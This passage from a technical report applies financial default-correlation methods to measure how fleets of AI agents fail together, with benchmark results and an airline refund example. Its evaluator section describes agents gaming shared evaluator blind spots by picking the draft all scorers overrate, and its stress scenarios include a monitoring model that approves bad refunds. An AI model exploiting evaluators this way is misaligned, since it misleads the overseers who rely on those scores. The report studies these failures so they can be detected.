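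*Wired* later called it the formula that killed Wall Street. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, agree that the model was implicated in the crisis but think *Wired*'s account needs qualifying. Donnelly and Embrechts also blame poor modelling of the US housing market, which a better copula would not have fixed.

### Testing the model on 67 language models

Chen compared the copula's predictions with a direct count. The main test used 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. A program checked each final answer against the answer key. All 67 models failed on 17 problems, so J was 5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%.

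| | J | Problems out of 330 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-factor model, using the 0/1 correlation (0.53) | 0.16% | 0.5 |
| Single-factor model, using the tetrachoric correlation (0.78) | 2.1% | 7 |
| Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for every pair | 2.3% | 8 |
| Clayton copula | 2.6% | 9 |
| Observed | 5.2% | 17 |

The first row reflects a mistake in an earlier version of Chen's analysis, which Chen later corrected. The mistake made joint failure look 32 times as common as the model predicted. With the tetrachoric correlation, joint failure is about 2.5 times as common as predicted (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4).

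A ratio of 2.5 is still large enough to need explaining. Giving every pair of the 67 models its own correlation, instead of using one for all of them, hardly changed the prediction, so the single correlation seems to explain little of the gap. (The pairwise estimates were inconsistent with one another, so Chen had to adjust them. This lowered the average from 0.78 to 0.74, which probably makes the remaining gap look somewhat larger than it is.) Missing tail dependence doesn't fully explain the gap either, because the Clayton copula has strong tail dependence and still predicted only half the observed rate.

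The single-factor model needs a correlation of 0.89 to reproduce the 17 joint failures, but the estimate from pairs of agents was 0.78. Before 2008, the model similarly needed different correlations to fit different layers of debt.

Turkmen and colleagues present the Gaussian copula as a trustworthy way to model joint errors, but Chen disputes this. The disagreement matters little for small groups of models. When Chen drew groups at random, the ratio of observed to predicted joint failures was 1.0 for pairs, which the copula fits by construction, and rose steadily to about 2.5 for the full pool.

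Chen repeated the test on other kinds of task. The last column compares the observed J with the single-factor prediction.

| Test | Models | Tasks | All failed | J (95% interval) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) | 2.5 |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) | 8.3 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) | 3.1 |
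| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (0–3%) | – |
| Science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) | – |

The models' correlation was lower on harder mathematics, which made the prediction smaller and raised the ratio to 8.3. With the correlation from the first test, the ratio would have been 3.3, so the higher figure does not mean that joint failure was more common there. The programming result is weak evidence of a gap, because the Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for every pair predicts about three joint failures, and five or more would occur by chance about one time in six.

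The 79 free-response questions in the science tests also appeared in multiple-choice form, and in that form there were almost no questions that every model got wrong. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 18 models guessed at random among four options, all 18 would get the same question wrong only 0.6% of the time. Agents rarely get a list of options in real work, so an operator who tests them with multiple-choice questions will probably underestimate J.

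But the free-response figure depends heavily on grading. A panel of five language models graded the answers by majority vote. If Chen had required all five to accept an answer, every tested model would have failed the same 19 questions, compared with only 3 if one acceptance had been enough.

### Tasks on which everything fails

Chen's explanation is that all the models fail on the same distinct set of tasks and fail independently, or nearly so, on the rest. This is a common shock that affects particular tasks instead of particular days.

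The example with agents that fail half the time shows why such a set is hard to detect from pairwise failure rates. Suppose all agents fail on the same quarter of tasks, and each fails independently with probability 1/3 on the rest. Each agent then fails on 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2 of tasks, and each pair fails together on 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3. Both figures match the Gaussian example exactly.

| Agents | J, Gaussian copula | J, distinct set of tasks |
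|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 25.0% |
| 67 | 1.5% | 25.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 25.0% |

Under the Gaussian copula, each extra agent raises the chance that at least one will succeed. With a distinct set, J levels off at 25%, and agents beyond the first few add almost nothing. Chen's ratio also rose with the number of models, which supports this explanation but does not show why every model failed on those tasks.

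A faulty answer key would produce the same pattern, because every model that solves the problem correctly would be marked as a failure, however many models there are. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how large this effect can be, using 66 image classifiers and 50,000 photographs that people had since relabelled. All 66 classifiers got 1,892 photographs wrong. Among those with a clear new label, 61% had originally been mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole collection. A tester would hope to find correctly labelled photographs of a single object in which no classifier named anything that was there, but only 11% were of this kind.

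Mathematics answers are easier to check than photographs, so the 61% may not apply to them. But *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that in several language-model benchmarks, including the school mathematics set GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was greater than the error rates reported for leading models. Faulty answer keys could explain the gap in Chen's main test only if they affected at least nine of the 17 problems, which is nearly 3% of the full set.

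The grader can also be wrong when the answer key is right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, the benchmark in Chen's main test. Such errors usually affect some models more than others, but when an answer can be written in several ways, the grader could mark every model wrong. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, one question went from no correct answers to 27 out of 28 after it changed from free text to multiple choice. The models may have known the answer but worded it differently from the key, or the options may have made the question easier.

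Chen does not report checking the 17 problems by hand. The best model got only 83.6% of the 330 right, which is low for a benchmark that Chen lists as saturated, meaning that leading models have nearly solved it. Strict grading could be one reason. Another could be that Chen excluded versions of the models designed for long reasoning.

The programming test is better protected against faulty answer keys because Chen kept only the 63 problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. Its five joint failures are therefore more likely to be real, but five is too few to measure the gap well.

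Some tasks may be beyond every model in the group, or impossible with the information provided. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), 17 models all failed on 188 questions from professional finance exams, and 141 of those questions had incomplete context. On 41 of the 188, all 17 chose the same wrong option, possibly because the answer key was wrong or the models shared a misconception. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of statistical reasoning, included a manual review of every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two of these questions had wrong answer keys, and the rest were hard, depended on an image or could not be answered as posed.

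Whether an operator should count these cases in J depends on their cause. A joint failure that appears only because the answer key is wrong should be removed. If a task is beyond every agent and also occurs in live work, the failures are real and should stay in.

### Measuring J for a fleet

The most reliable way to estimate J is to count the tasks on which every agent failed and divide by the number of tasks. Suppose the airline adds its third agent, C, to the test of 1,000 refund requests. Agent C fails on 110 requests, including 48 that the first agent also fails and 48 that the second also fails. All three fail on 40, so the estimate of J is 4.0%.

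The count needs an interval, because another 1,000 requests would give a different number. The Clopper–Pearson interval is exact in the sense that it uses the binomial distribution directly, which matters when there are few joint failures. Its lower limit is the value of J at which 40 or more joint failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the value at which 40 or fewer would. For K joint failures in n tasks, a spreadsheet can calculate the limits as

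lower = BETA.INV(0.025, K, n − K + 1)
upper = BETA.INV(0.975, K + 1, n − K).

Here the limits are 2.9% and 5.4%. If K is 0, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is about 3.7/n. The rule of three gives 3/n because it puts the whole 5% on one side. The interval assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the fleet's work. If 30 of the 40 requests are about one cancelled flight, the airline has much less evidence than the interval implies.

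The next step is to compare the count of joint failures with the prediction of a single-factor model fitted with the tetrachoric correlation. For the airline, the model predicts about 29 joint failures, just inside the interval. A count well above the prediction would suggest a distinct set of tasks on which every agent fails. A count close to the prediction would do little to rule out such a set, because with only three agents the two explanations predict similar counts.

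Someone should inspect all 40 requests, whatever the result of the comparison. The inspector can give each request to an experienced employee with only the information the agents had, and hide the answer key until the employee has decided.

| Finding | What to do with the count | What to do about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The key or grader was wrong | Regrade every agent and recount | Correct the key |
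| Information was missing | Keep the case if live requests also lack it | Add the information |
| The employee also failed | Keep it | Send such requests to a specialist |
| The employee succeeded | Keep it | Look for a weakness or source that the agents share |

Suppose the key was wrong on 12 of the 40, and all three agents had been right. The count falls to 28, and J falls to 2.8%, with an interval of 1.9% to 4.0%. Each agent's failures and each pair's joint failures also fall by 12, so the airline has to refit the model, which now predicts about 19. The gap between the count and the prediction is still about ten requests, although J has fallen by almost a third. An analyst who corrected only the count would compare 28 with the old prediction of 29 and wrongly conclude that the gap had disappeared.

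When the agents repeat an error in the answer key, their answers are scored as correct, so inspecting only joint failures will miss these requests. The airline should also have someone check a random sample of the requests that every agent apparently got right.

### How many tasks a rare J requires

The estimate's precision depends mainly on the number of joint failures, not the number of tasks. With ten joint failures, the interval runs from about half the estimate to nearly double it. With 100, it extends about 20% either way.

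| True J | Tasks for a 95% chance of at least one joint failure | Tasks for about 10 | Tasks for about 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

An operator can reduce the number of attempts by testing the agents in sequence. Once one agent succeeds on a task, it can't be a joint failure, so the other agents don't need to attempt it. With 10,000 requests, agent A would attempt all of them, agent B only the 1,000 or so that A failed, and agent C only the 480 or so that both had failed. That takes about 11,500 attempts instead of 30,000. The airline would still need the full failure matrix for a smaller sample, because testing in sequence doesn't measure how often B and C fail together when A succeeds.

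If the test includes a higher share of hard tasks than live work does, J will come out too high unless the operator calculates it separately for easy and hard tasks and weights each result by that type's share of live work.

In a large fleet, total failure is too strict a standard. If 1,000 copies of an agent attempt a task and each has a 1% chance of success, about ten will succeed, so the task will almost never count towards J even though about 99% of the fleet fails. It is more useful to report J together with the share of tasks on which at least 90% of agents fail. For copies of one agent, the operator can estimate this share with far fewer than 1,000 runs per task. If 30 runs of a task all fail, the rule of three puts the chance of success below 10% with about 95% confidence, and the operator can stop running a task as soon as a few attempts have succeeded.

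## Inferring hidden shared causes from live records and unlabelled outputs

Live records cover the tasks and conditions the fleet met, including any that no one thought to test. But two agents rarely do the same live task, so an operator can't use these records to fill in a failure matrix. The operator can still count how many agents fail each day and see how much that number varies.

### Excess variance

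The formula for the effective number of agents came from the variance of the share of agents that fail. For N agents with failure rate p and error correlation ρ, multiplying that variance by N² gives the variance of the daily count:

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If 1,000 agents fail independently, each on 1% of days, the daily number of failures has a variance of 9.9 and a standard deviation of 3.1. Suppose the records show an average of 10 failures a day with a standard deviation of 10. The variance is then 100, which is larger by a factor of about 10.1. Setting 1 + 999ρ equal to that factor gives a pairwise correlation ρ of about 0.009.

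Comparing agents two at a time would not reveal a correlation this small. A given pair would fail together on 0.019% of days instead of 0.010%, which over 250 days is an expected 0.05 joint failures instead of 0.025. The operator would almost certainly see none in either case. The daily count reveals the correlation because it pools all 499,500 pairs.

Excess variance is the variance beyond what independent failures would produce. The test for it sums the squared differences between each day's count and the average, then divides by the average. With 250 days of independent failures, the result should be about 249 and exceed 287 only 5% of the time. The fleet in the example would score about 2,500. A score of 287 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.00015, so the test is very sensitive in a large fleet. Permanent differences between agents don't cause false alarms, because they make the count of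 independent failures vary slightly less.

Researchers have studied this pattern most closely in company defaults. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (Mori, 2026) uses yearly figures for firms that Moody's rated from 1920 to 2023. About 1.6% of firms defaulted per year, and the correlation between two firms was only about 0.011. For 2,573 firms, the average in the data, that correlation implies a variance in the number of defaults about 30 times what independent defaults would produce.

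### Ruling out workload and season

Excess variance is evidence that failure rates rose and fell together, but the reason may be harmless. Suppose the airline's fleet is expected to have 8 failures on each of 200 ordinary days and 18 on each of 50 busy days, because the agents handle more requests on busy days. The average is 10 a day, and the difference between the two kinds of day adds 0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 8² = 16 to the variance. The daily count would therefore have a variance of about 26 even if failures were independent. If the observed variance is 100, workload accounts for 16 of the excess of about 90, leaving about 74 unexplained.

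When there are many drivers, such as weekday, request type and software version, it is easier to divide the record into periods with equal numbers of expected failures. Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007) did this for US company defaults in *Common Failings*. They first estimated each firm's risk of default from its debts, its recent share return, interest rates and the stock market. They then divided the record so that each period had the same number of expected defaults, such as eight, which made periods shorter when risks were higher. If the drivers explained all the clustering, the number of defaults per period would follow a Poisson distribution, with a mean and variance of eight for periods with eight expected defaults, and one period's count would not help to predict the next.

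The airline could use periods with ten expected failures. Each would last a day and a quarter in ordinary times and just over half a day in busy ones.

Das and colleagues studied 495 defaults among 2,770 firms. Default counts varied more than the observed drivers could explain at every period length they tried, from periods with two expected defaults to periods with ten. At all but the shortest length, periods with many defaults also tended to follow one another. Growth in industrial production seemed to be a missing driver, but adding it did not remove the excess variation. The observed drivers still explained most of the clustering. Matching the rest required an extra correlation of only 1–4% between firms' hidden scores, compared with 14–20% in another study that had not removed the effect of any drivers.

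The operator should choose the drivers before looking at the result and measure them separately from the failures. Yesterday's failure count is a poor driver because it would absorb the effect of any hidden cause that lasts more than a day.

Measurement errors can also affect every agent at once. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traces errors on two public leaderboards to the measuring software, including a grader that did not run and a cost that the software counted twice. The results had looked ordinary. If a fleet's failure detector stops working on some days, the recorded number of failures drops for all agents at once, so days with unusually few failures deserve investigation too.

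### Models with a hidden common factor

If excess variance remains after these checks, one explanation is a hidden common factor, an unobserved condition that raises or lowers all agents' failure rates together. Statisticians call it frailty. Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009), in *Frailty Correlated Default*, added one to a model of company defaults. Put in terms of agents, the failure rate of agent i on day t is

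rate = exp(a + b·Vₜ + c·Uᵢₜ + Yₜ),

where Vₜ stands for conditions that affect everyone, such as workload, Uᵢₜ for the agent's own characteristics, such as its model version, and Yₜ for the hidden factor. The values of a, b and c come from the data. When Y rises by 0.7, every agent's failure rate doubles.

Failures provide information about Y, which nobody observes. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would raise the expected number of failures from 10 a day to 20. If the fleet then has 17 failures in a day, the chance that the fault is present rises to 24%, because 17 failures are about six times as likely with the fault as without it. One such day is not alarming, since a healthy fleet would have 17 or more failures about one day in 40, but three in a row raise the chance to 92%, provided the fault would have lasted all three days.

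Duffie and colleagues fitted their model to 2,793 US firms from 1979 to 2004. The hidden factor alone made default rates about three times as high in 2001 as in 1995. To see how much it mattered for a portfolio, they forecast how many of the 1,813 firms active in January 1998 would default over the next five years, under three assumptions about how the firms shared the factor.

| Hidden factor | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
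|---|---|---|
| Separate for each firm | 144 | 150 |
| Same uncertain starting level, separate changes afterwards | 180 | 204 |
| Shared throughout | 216 | 265 |

The actual number was 195. Each firm's own chance of default is the same in all three rows, so the results differ only because of what the firms share. The middle row shows that a shared condition matters even if it never changes again, as long as nobody knows its current level. A fleet may have such a condition from its first day, such as a flaw in the base model.

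The factor barely changed predictions of which firms would default. An operator could therefore predict each agent's failures as well as possible and still badly underestimate the number of failures in the fleet's worst year.

The method needs a long record. A typical disturbance in the hidden factor took an estimated three years or so to fade by half, and even 25 years of data did not give a precise estimate of that rate. If a fleet's hidden factor changed as slowly, an operator with eight months of records would see it at roughly one level and assume that level was normal. *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing* (Luo, Tang and Wang, 2009) simulated defaults from the Duffie model and concluded that short histories and wrong models could each explain part of the mispricing of collateralised debt obligations before the financial crisis.

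### Contagion and the reflection problem

Duffie and colleagues left out contagion, which can produce the same clusters. The usual model for it is a Hawkes process, in which every failure temporarily raises the rate of further failures:

rate at time t = μ + sum over earlier failures of nβ exp(−β × time since that failure).

Here μ is the rate of original failures, n is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, and β is how quickly the effect fades. If n is below 1, each original failure grows into a cluster of 1/(1 − n) failures on average. If n is 1 or more, the process has no stable level.

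If each cluster of failures ends within the day, the variance of the daily count is roughly the mean divided by (1 − n)². The example fleet, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, would fit a Hawkes process with n = 0.68, in which about three original failures a day each grow into a cluster of about three. A hidden factor that makes the expected number of failures vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 9.5 would fit equally well. The two explanations call for different remedies, because cutting the links between agents stops contagion but does nothing about a faulty model that they all use.

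An operator who knows when each failure happened and has a log of which agents read one another's messages and files can look for the following differences.

| | Hidden common factor | Contagion |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate just before the first failure | Already raised | Normal |
| Failure rate after a failure | High until the condition ends | Jumps, then fades |
| Agents that fail next | Any that are exposed to the condition | Those that received something from a failed agent |
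| Effect of isolating the failed agents | None on the others | The cluster stops growing |

Suppose agents normally fail in 0.1% of hours. In the hour after a research agent fails, 3% of the agents that read its notes fail, and so do 1% of those that didn't. The rise from 0.1% to 1% can't have come through the notes. The notes may have caused the other two percentage points, but agents that read the same notes probably have other things in common too. Nagaraj and Lee make a similar point about their own model. It treats shared tools and communication as independent links between agents, though they expect agents that share tools to be the ones that talk to each other.

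Timing can also mislead when agents share a hidden factor. Each failure is evidence that the factor is high, so an observer should immediately raise the estimated risk for every other agent. Das and colleagues give the example of Enron and WorldCom, whose collapses revealed accounting practices that other firms might also have been using. The estimated risk of those other firms jumped after each collapse, as it would under contagion, even though any false accounts predated the collapses.

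Daily or yearly totals contain even less information. Mori proved that a common-factor model and a model in which the default probability varies from year to year give the same distribution of yearly counts. Mori then tested whether adding contagion to the varying probability improved the fit to 104 years of data. One form of contagion, in which each default raises the risk for the remaining firms, did improve the fit, though the evidence was weak for the safest firms. In a second form, a single infectious default exposes every firm and further ones add nothing. There, the varying probability accounted for most of the effect. The result for the first form held under a more flexible model of the varying probability, but an even more flexible one might account for it too.

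Including both a hidden factor and contagion in one model is better than assuming one and testing for the other. In *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018) modelled US defaults using observed drivers, a hidden factor and contagion. They found strong evidence of contagion, and their model left no significant clustering unexplained. So at least some of what a model without contagion attributes to a hidden factor may be contagion.

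Agents may also react to the fleet's average behaviour. If every agent adds half of the average harm to its own, a shock of 10 raises the average by 20, the same amount as a shock of 20 would if the agents ignored each other. The economist Charles Manski named this ambiguity the reflection problem in 1993, because a person and their mirror image also move together, and an observer can't tell from the movements alone which one is causing the other to move.

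Nagaraj and Lee conclude that separating the mechanisms takes deliberate design, not just more data. For example, the airline could randomly choose half of its groups and give each a private notes file for a month. A hidden factor would affect both halves equally, while contagion through the notes would stay inside each group in the half with private files. The choice should be random because managers might otherwise pick groups that already had fewer problems.

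### Comparing a bottom-up estimate with a top-down one

Nagaraj and Lee also propose estimating the fleet's risk in two ways that use different information, and treating a lasting gap between the estimates as a sign of a missing cause.

The bottom-up estimate comes from the fleet's architecture. For each kind of harm, the operator works out the reach, which is the most harm the agents could do, and the containment capacity, which is the most that the controls could prevent or reverse in time. In a given state of the world, the net exposure is

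share of reach in use × reach − share of controls working × containment capacity.

The 1,000 refund agents from an earlier section can pay out at most £4 million in error. Suppose the controls can block or recover £1 million. On a normal day, with 5% of this reach in use and all the controls working, the net exposure is £0.2 million − £1 million, or −£0.8 million. On a bad day, with 60% of the reach in use and the reviewers so overloaded that only 40% of the controls work, it is £2.4 million − £0.4 million, or £2 million. The risk estimate is the expected shortfall over all such states. The subtraction makes sense only for reversible harm, so Nagaraj and Lee instead set a limit on the probability of irreversible harm.

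The top-down estimate leaves out the architecture and models past harm as a function of a few observable drivers, including the frequency of attacks, the concentration of suppliers, the number of steps between human checks and the time since the last validation.

Their theorem 2.13 describes the gap. Let R be the bottom-up risk and x the drivers. The best prediction of R from x is the average of R for that value of x, and

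variance of R = variance of the prediction + average variance of R once x is known.

The two estimates always agree if the last term is zero. Otherwise, R depends on something that x doesn't capture. In a simulation, three drivers contributed a variance of 1.74 and random noise contributed 0.09, so the drivers explained 95% of the variance. Adding a hidden cause with a variance of 1.44 reduced their share to 53% (1.74 out of 3.27). When the estimates continue to differ, Nagaraj and Lee advise looking for a hidden factor, a path for contagion or a gap in the inventory, instead of adjusting one estimate to match the other.

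Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than Nagaraj and Lee suggest. They write that it certifies that the drivers capture the fleet's risk, but the theorem only compares the drivers with the bottom-up estimate. A dependency that nobody knows about, such as a login service shared by the payment tool and the booking system, will be missing from both estimates, so they can agree while both are too low. The operator should therefore also compare each estimate with the harm that occurred.

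A gap doesn't prove a hidden cause either, since it can also appear when someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship. Adding more drivers always improves the fit to the original data, so the fair test is how well the drivers predict later months. Nagaraj and Lee have not tried the comparison on a real fleet.

### Failures that nobody has labelled

All of these methods need a record of failures. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up, the day's failure count doesn't include that refusal. Having a second agent check the first helps only when the two disagree.

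In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give a way to prove that two models share some errors without knowing any right answers. They take pairs of claims in which exactly one must be true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, and ask both models about each claim separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on the share on which they make the same mistake.

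In one example, two models judge 100 pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The shared error rate is 10%, and the lower bound is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both reject it, their answers are consistent and look the same as two correct answers.

An operator without labels can't raise the lower bound unless they assume something about which claims are true. The upper bound is the share of pairs in which both models accept a common claim, which is usually too high to be of much use. If that share is 80% in the example, the operator knows only that the shared error rate is between 6% and 80%.

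Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on five sets of claims, four of which allowed such pairs. When they simply asked the models for a yes or no, the lower bound captured 71–98% of shared errors. Much of this was due to the models' tendency to say yes, and correcting for it reduced the range to 30–78%. On three of the four sets, 8–37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, while the lower bound was 2–11%.

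The bound is least useful for consistent models. An operator who trains agents never to contradict themselves can push it towards zero without correcting any mistakes, so a falling bound should be read as progress only if accuracy also improves on a sample of independently checked answers.

An airline could ask two agents, in separate sessions, whether a customer is owed a refund and whether the same customer is not owed a refund. The two statements must contradict each other, because "the customer is owed a refund" and "the customer is owed a voucher" can both be true, and accepting both would then be correct. A single template that pairs compatible statements like these could produce hundreds of false alarms.

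The lower bound doesn't identify which other agreed answers are wrong. To find them, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a claim. They measured the detector's performance by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen shared error above a randomly chosen correct agreement. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

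The detector scored 0.82 on new claims from the same set it had trained on. Two versions scored 0.64 and 0.66 on sets they had not seen, and some individual results were worse than guessing, with a low of 0.11. A detector trained on another kind of work can therefore direct reviewers to answers that don't need checking.

A simpler score did nearly as well. The researchers had trained a small classifier, called a probe, on each model's activations to judge whether a claim was true. They ranked agreed claims by how unsure the less certain probe was. This scored 0.71 with one kind of probe and 0.77 with another, without the labels used to train the detector. If reviewers could check only a tenth of the agreed claims, choosing them by this score would find errors in 23% of those checked, compared with 10% in a random sample. But the score requires access to the activations, which a firm that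 rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

Reading both models' activations gave no advantage over reading the better one's alone. The detector seems to pick up signs that an individual model is wrong, rather than signs specific to shared error. An operator with limited access could therefore start with one model.

### Errors that every evaluator shares

Many operators use several language models to score their agents' work and treat disagreement between the scores as a warning. Suppose three evaluators give a reply 8, 8 and 7 out of 10. The reply may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three evaluators may have overrated it by about the same amount. The operator can't tell which from the scores or from how much they disagree, because both are the same in either case.

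Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove in general that an error shared by all the evaluators can't be identified from their scores alone, however many evaluators or replies there are. Each score is the true quality plus an error, so adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves the scores unchanged. To identify such an error, the operator needs an outside reference or an extra assumption. Gorbett and colleagues' detector doesn't contradict this, because they used labelled claims to train it and to fit the probes.

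The danger is greater if an agent drafts several replies and sends the one with the highest average score, because this favours replies that all the evaluators overrate. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on the average amount by which the chosen reply's score exceeds its quality. The part of the limit that depends on the number of drafts rises by about 40% between 10 and 100 drafts.

An outside reference has errors of its own. Suppose the error in the evaluators' average score has a variance of 4, and the operator measures it against the ratings of an employee whose errors have a variance of 3. The measured variance is 7, and the operator can't tell the employee's errors from an error that the evaluators share. Two references solve this if their errors are independent of each other and of the evaluators' errors. The operator calculates the evaluators' errors against each reference and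 takes the covariance between the two sets. The covariance is 4 because the references' own errors cancel out on average.

For refunds, the operator could use a program that applies the fare rules and an employee who works from the customer's contract as references, since the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Two similar language models would be a poor choice for that reason.

### A shock that has not happened yet

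Fleet B from the first section has a 0.1% chance each day of losing all 1,000 agents. Its error correlation is about 0.10, and its daily failure count has a long-run standard deviation of about 31. But there is a 78% chance that 250 days will pass without a shock. The daily count will then average 9 with a standard deviation of 3, just as it would for independent agents, and the operator will estimate a correlation near 0.

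If the record contains one shock, the estimate jumps to about 0.31. No 250-day record of fleet B gives an estimate close to the true value.

Fitting more elaborate models to the quiet 250-day record doesn't reveal the danger. A hidden-factor model would show a factor that hardly varies, and a Hawkes model would show that failures don't trigger others. Both results would be correct for those 250 days. Comparing a bottom-up estimate with a top-down one could reveal the danger only if the bottom-up estimate already included the cause of the shock.

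By the rule of three, the chance of a shock could still be as high as 1.2% a day after 250 days without one, which would make the correlation about 0.57. The record is therefore compatible with any correlation from 0 to about 0.57, and an operator who reports an estimate of 0 should report that range with it. Stopping a shared service in a test can show how many agents would fail with it, but not how often it will fail on its own.

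## Choosing stress scenarios

A stress scenario describes adverse conditions in enough detail for an operator to calculate or test what the fleet would do in them. An operator whose records contain no shock has to work out what one would look like. According to the Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), banks may need scenarios with no basis in past events, for example if their historical data "do not contain a severe crisis episode".

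A longer incident record doesn't always solve the problem, particularly for attacks. Nagaraj and Lee argue that most attackers want money and choose small, easy targets, so the record mostly reflects their attacks. The few attackers who want to bring down a whole fleet hardly appear in it, so five hundred recorded thefts are poor evidence about sabotage.

### Sensitivity tests, scenario analysis and reverse stress tests

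A sensitivity test changes one condition and holds the rest fixed. For example, an airline could increase its payment tool's response time from one second to ten, then to thirty, and count the wrong refunds each time. This takes little effort and shows which conditions matter on their own, but it can miss failures that occur only when two conditions change together.

Scenario analysis changes several conditions at once to follow a coherent story. For example, a storm cancels flights, refund requests triple, the payment tool slows down under the load, and the reviewers fall behind. Its weakness is that someone has to think of the story first.

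A reverse stress test starts from an unacceptable outcome and works back to the conditions that would produce it. The Basel Committee (2009) included such tests in principles meant to correct the weaknesses that the financial crisis had exposed in banks' stress tests. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) quotes the committee's passage on their aim, which was to "uncover hidden risks and interactions among risks".

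### A reverse stress test for refund agents

The steps for a fleet are:

1. Choose an outcome the operator can't accept, with an amount and a time limit.
2. Calculate what would have to happen to produce it.
3. Search the dependency inventory for shared causes that could make it happen.
4. List the controls that would have to fail too, and check whether the same cause would disable them.
5. Fix the weakness, then start again from step 2.

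For example, a large airline might run the 1,000 refund agents from earlier sections, each able to make up to 40 refunds an hour, each worth up to £50. Its managers might decide that losing £1 million in wrong refunds within a day is unacceptable. They should base this figure on what the business can bear, not on its worst day so far.

| Agents that go wrong | Wrong £50 refunds per agent per hour | Time to lose £1 million |
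|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 30 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 hours |
| 250 | 40 | 2 hours |
| 100 | 40 | 5 hours |
| 1 | 40 | 3 weeks |

If the airline can always stop its agents within two hours, at least 250 of them have to go wrong. It can therefore ignore faults that affect only one agent and look for shared causes that could affect 250 or more, and for anything that would delay the stop beyond two hours.

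Several stress scenarios follow from the inventory. A wrong line in the fare rules could make every delayed passenger eligible for £50. A model update could make the agents give in to customers who insist. The payment tool could pay a refund but report an error, so that the agent tries again.

On an ordinary day, each agent makes four refunds an hour, averaging £40 each, which comes to £160,000 an hour for the fleet. If the payment fault makes every refund go out three times, the airline loses £320,000 an hour, or £640,000 before the two-hour stop, which is within the £1 million limit. On the day of a storm, each agent makes 12 refunds an hour, so the same fault loses the airline £960,000 an hour and exceeds the limit in just over an hour.

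| Control | Why it doesn't prevent the loss |
|---|---|
| Limit of 40 refunds per agent per hour | Twelve refunds that each go out three times make only 36 payments |
| Alarm on total refunds | It counts the payments that the tool confirms, and the tool is reporting errors |
| Staff who check a sample | Each refund is correct when they look at it alone, and the storm has tripled their work |
| Recalling payments from the bank | It takes longer than an hour |

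The storm also makes the fault more likely, because tripling a payment tool's workload increases its chance of timing out. An operator who tested the storm and the slow tool separately would have found each tolerable.

The airline can give every refund a unique reference, so that the payment service refuses repeats, and take the alarm's figures from its bank account. It can also have the payment service cap the whole fleet's payments at £500,000 an hour. This leaves room for a storm day's £480,000 of correct refunds and limits total payments over two hours to £1 million. The cap is the most dependable of these changes because it works even if nobody notices the fault. Similarly, in Nagaraj and Lee's model, detecting an irreversible transfer afterwards does nothing to reduce the harm, so the operator has to remove the agents' permission to make such transfers or reduce the number of agents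 exposed to the same cause.

### Common shocks: wrong, missing or changed

The first set of scenarios comes from the inventory. For each item, the operator asks what the fleet would do if that item were wrong, missing or changed.

| Entry | Wrong | Missing | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare rules | Every group makes the same mistake | Agents refuse requests, or answer from memory | Agents read the wrong column of a new layout |
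| Base model | Agents agree with whatever customers want | Agents stop, or switch to a fallback model | Old prompts have different effects on the new version |
| Payment tool | It pays but reports an error | Refunds pile up | It now expects pence where agents enter pounds |
| Monitoring model | It approves bad refunds | Agents run unwatched, or all halt | It flags three times as many cases |

The smaller airline's inventory, shown earlier, has 14 distinct entries (three base models, one set of training chats, two sets of prompts, two tools, two keys, the fare rules, two cloud regions and the service desk). That makes 42 scenarios, which a small team can go through in a few days.

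People usually fill in the "missing" column first because everyone has experienced an outage. Failures in the "wrong" column often cause larger losses. For example, agents stop making payments if their payment tool is missing but continue if it is faulty.

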